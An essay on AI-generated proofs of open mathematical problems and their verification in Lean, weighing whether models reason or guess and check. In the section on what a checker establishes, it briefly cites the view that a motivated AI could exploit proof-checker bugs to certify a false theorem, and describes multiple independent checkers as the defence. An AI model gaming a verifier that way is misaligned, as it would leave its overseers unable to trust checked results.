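Mossel's worry that a theorem might be in the training data, worded differently, is hard to dismiss for an obscure result but far-fetched for a problem that specialists had worked on for decades, since they would probably have noticed a solution. Even a second proof of a solved problem can be informative. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes how OpenAI's model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Anthropic employees then gave the problem to their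 own model, which often took a different route. A model that had merely copied OpenAI's proof would have taken the same route.

### What a checker establishes

Lean is a programming language for proofs. The writer expresses each definition and step as code, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by Lean's rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a random process wrote the code.

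A proof that Lean accepts could still mislead people, for instance if its writer had defined "prime" oddly and so proved something trivial. In November 2026, volunteers had to certify a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they checked:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
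2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file.

The fourth check exists because kernels can have bugs. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (the title is ironic), notes that such bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1 in the past. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. But to be accepted here, a false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in every checker.

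Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote con-leche, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. That would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only check on Claude's work, but Lean's official kernel and the third-party checkers produced the same result.

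### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT puzzles with *n* variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* > 0. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input" (presumably beyond setting the problem). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. The statement does not give the number of failed runs.

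OpenAI's model independently found a refutation of its own. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which is roughly 2 to the power of

*C* × *n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

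This makes the algorithm useless in practice but more interesting as evidence. It is no faster than brute force at any size a computer can handle, and its advantage appears only in an argument about all values of *n*, so nobody could have found it by running many candidate programs and keeping the fastest.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but Szeider confirms that this version still states a subexponential running time. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

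The length of the Claude run also bears on LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If each of the 14 million tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the run beyond repair, such a run would succeed less than once in a million attempts. Irreparable errors must have been much rarer than that, presumably because the model could abandon a bad line of argument and start another.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

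In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four inputs:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of an input is the change in *f* when that input flips, squared and averaged over all 16 cases. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02.

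The conjecture is about polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has variance *v* and degree *d* (the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term), some input must have an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, no matter how many inputs there are.

This matters for quantum computing because a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input *T* times. An ordinary computer can read the most influential input variable, then the most influential one left, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant. If the conjecture is true, the ordinary computer doesn't need many more readings than the quantum computer did, so quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings.

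The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that runs a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice along the way. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know how much of the work the surrounding program did and how much the model did.

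People have checked this proof as well. Four computer scientists who had settled a special case in August read it and wrote an exposition for other experts. They told PSI that the proof combines several lines of earlier work "in a rather magical way". People had published the earlier ideas, but the combination was new.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The version that Aaronson considers easiest to understand compares the primes with a lottery that picks each number *x* with probability 1/ln *x*. The hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from the lottery's average count by much more than √*n*. Up to a million, the lottery would pick about 78,600 numbers on average. There are 78,498 primes, so the difference is a little over 100, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

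On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He contributed much more to it than anyone did to finding the 3-SAT algorithm. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Leo Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

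*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he decided to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the right analogue for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument repeatedly applies a transformation called a theta lift, and Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over prime powers up to *X*. Alpöge expects this choice to astonish other mathematicians.

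The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge didn't release a written version, because it runs to more than 250,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and running them through Lean's kernel. He also had a second, independently written kernel check the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. He found no errors. His guide for human readers, still a draft in late November, was 265 pages long and rested on 13 numbered hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. So mathematicians could be confident that the proof was valid long before they understood it.

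On the day of the announcement, a colleague posted a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, so a sceptic might suspect that Claude had seen a human proof. But Mowshowitz reports that Masullo's approach differs from Claude's and that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. That is a fair description of the Riemann proof, though for the 3-SAT algorithm people supplied the agenda but not the initial strategies.

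### Guessing and checking

Perhaps all these successes come from guessing and checking, in which a model generates many candidate proofs, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and one eventually passes by luck.

Suppose that a proof needs 30 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. There are then 10³⁰ possible paths. A program that guesses blindly and checks a million complete attempts has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁴ of finding the right one. If a model instead makes each choice correctly with probability *q*, an attempt succeeds with probability *q*³⁰. To expect one success in a million attempts, we need

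*q*³⁰ = 10⁻⁶, so *q* = 10⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.63

The model must therefore choose correctly about 63% of the time, where a blind guesser would manage 10%. Even a large increase in the number of attempts doesn't lower this figure much:

| Complete attempts | Chance of a correct choice needed at each step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 1 million | 0.63 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 |
| 1 trillion | 0.40 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.10 (blind guessing) |

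With a million attempts, repetition improves the odds by a factor of 10⁶, while the model's guidance improves them by a factor of 10²⁴.

The model probably made fewer than a million attempts at the 3-SAT algorithm. If a complete attempt took 20,000 tokens, a run of 14 million tokens would allow 700 attempts. To expect one success among them on a proof with 30 such choices, the model would have to make each choice correctly about 80% of the time. Even if Anthropic had made a thousand such runs and reported only the one that worked, the total would be 700,000 attempts.

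The example assumes that only one path leads to a proof, but many theorems have several proofs. Even if a trillion of the 10³⁰ paths worked, a million blind attempts would have only about a 1 in 10¹² chance of success.

A better objection is that Lean can check parts of a proof separately. Suppose someone has already divided the proof into six lemmas (intermediate results) that take five choices each. Each lemma has only 100,000 possible paths, so a blind program could try every path for all six in 600,000 attempts. A critic could say that whoever found the lemmas did the difficult part of the proof.

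That is often true, but a large part of a mathematician's job is finding lemmas that are true, short enough to prove and sufficient for the theorem. Alpöge supplied some of the plan for the Riemann proof. If the model had no human input on the 3-SAT algorithm, the plan for it must have come from the model.

The calculation doesn't show what the guidance consists of. The model may have learned from millions of pages of mathematics which moves tend to be promising, without applying any general rule of inference. On the functional account, this would still count as reasoning if it worked often enough. A strict process account would require more, and a finished proof can't show whether the model met that requirement, because the proof's steps can be valid without being the ones the model used to find it. To learn how the model found the proof, researchers would have to intervene on its internal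 activity during the search, as Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the Dallas and Austin example.

Still, the guidance must have been at least partly sensitive to logic. If the model had only learned to write text that sounds like mathematics, each step would be plausible, but the steps would have no tendency to fit together into a valid proof.

### Where the soundness comes from

Kambhampati objects to treating chains of thought as records of thinking, but he and his colleagues recommend using language models to generate candidate solutions, which an external checker then accepts or rejects. On this view, the checker provides soundness, the guarantee that every solution the system accepts is correct.

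He is right about soundness. If an engineer replaced the model with UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks every token with equal probability, the combined system would be just as sound. Aaronson's survey of the results also supports him. By 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, but researchers had retracted several that lacked one. The models evidently produce some wrong arguments that look right, at least to their developers.

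But a system with UNIFORM in it would never prove anything of interest. Lean has been available for more than a decade and didn't find these proofs by itself. We can believe the result because Lean checked it, but something else has to explain how the system produced a correct proof.

Anthropic's provenance statement doesn't specify whether the model could use the Lean proof checker during its search. If it could, Lean did some of the work of distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. Otherwise, the model had to do this on its own, at least well enough to end up with a correct algorithm.

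### Who or what did the reasoning

The answer partly depends on where we draw the boundary between a model and the system around it. The Decoder describes a typical arrangement at Anthropic in which separate copies of the model work on a problem in isolation. One copy then summarises their ideas and passes them to further copies, which continue independently. A proof produced this way may combine one copy's plan with another's lemma, so the whole argument need not come from any single copy.

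On the process account, the whole system, including Lean, has the best claim to reason, because it accepts a conclusion only if the conclusion follows. The model still contributes to that reasoning, and researchers could measure how much by running the same harness with a weaker model, and then the stronger model without the harness. PSI could settle Aaronson's uncertainty about its system by running these tests. The 3-SAT result suggests that no particular harness was essential, since two companies with different models reached similar results independently.

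The Riemann proof is puzzling on the agent account. Its 17 million lines contain an argument, but on Boghossian's view machines don't make inferences, and no person has yet read the whole proof. Mathematicians have inferred that the hypothesis is true from the fact that the checkers accepted the proof, which is a different and much shorter inference. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is less puzzling because several people have followed all of it.

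### Failures that nobody announces

Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. OpenAI's release of 6 October is a partial exception. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that the AI solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from the release, and he assumes that OpenAI had tried it.

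This hardly affects the claim that these systems can sometimes find long, original proofs, because luck doesn't produce even one such proof in any realistic number of attempts. It matters much more for claims about reliability. Someone who heard only about the 372 successes might expect the systems to solve the next open problem too, but the record suggests a chance of less than one in ten.

Unreported failures could also hide a pattern in which AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers this a reasonable suspicion about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out in advance as a test. That is a good answer to the charge that someone chose the problem after seeing the result, but the Riemann hypothesis is only one problem, and an expert guided the work.

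In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up guessing what AI will prove next, but still believes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. An unaided AI proof would refute him, which makes his prediction more useful than the claim that AI only recombines what it has seen, unless the people who make that claim specify what would count as something other than recombination.

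### Ordinary problems and fields without a checker

These proofs provide little evidence about how a chatbot will handle an ordinary question. The 3-SAT algorithm and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof came from models unavailable to the public, and the algorithm took 14 million tokens, far more than a typical answer. We could trust a person who had proved either theorem to solve a school problem about kiwis, but Rodney Brooks warned against making the same inference about machines. Researchers have to test models on easier problems separately, using altered versions and repeated runs.

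Mathematics also has the rare advantage that a program can check whether an attempt is correct, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. No program can check in the same way whether a historian has identified the cause of a war or whether a doctor has made the best diagnosis. Lean could confirm that the diagnosis follows from certain premises, but somebody would still have to find out whether the premises are true of the patient. In such fields, people have to rely more on the model's own judgement, and the retracted proofs are a reason to be careful about doing so.

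Forecasting is another such field. Mowshowitz reports that someone asked Claude how likely an effort of this kind was to prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A forecast isn't necessarily bad because an unlikely event happens, but Mowshowitz finds several mistakes in Claude's reasoning. The worst was that Claude ignored the hint in the question that somebody might already have a proof. Human forecasters also did badly. A week before the announcement, they still expected a proof in about 2035.
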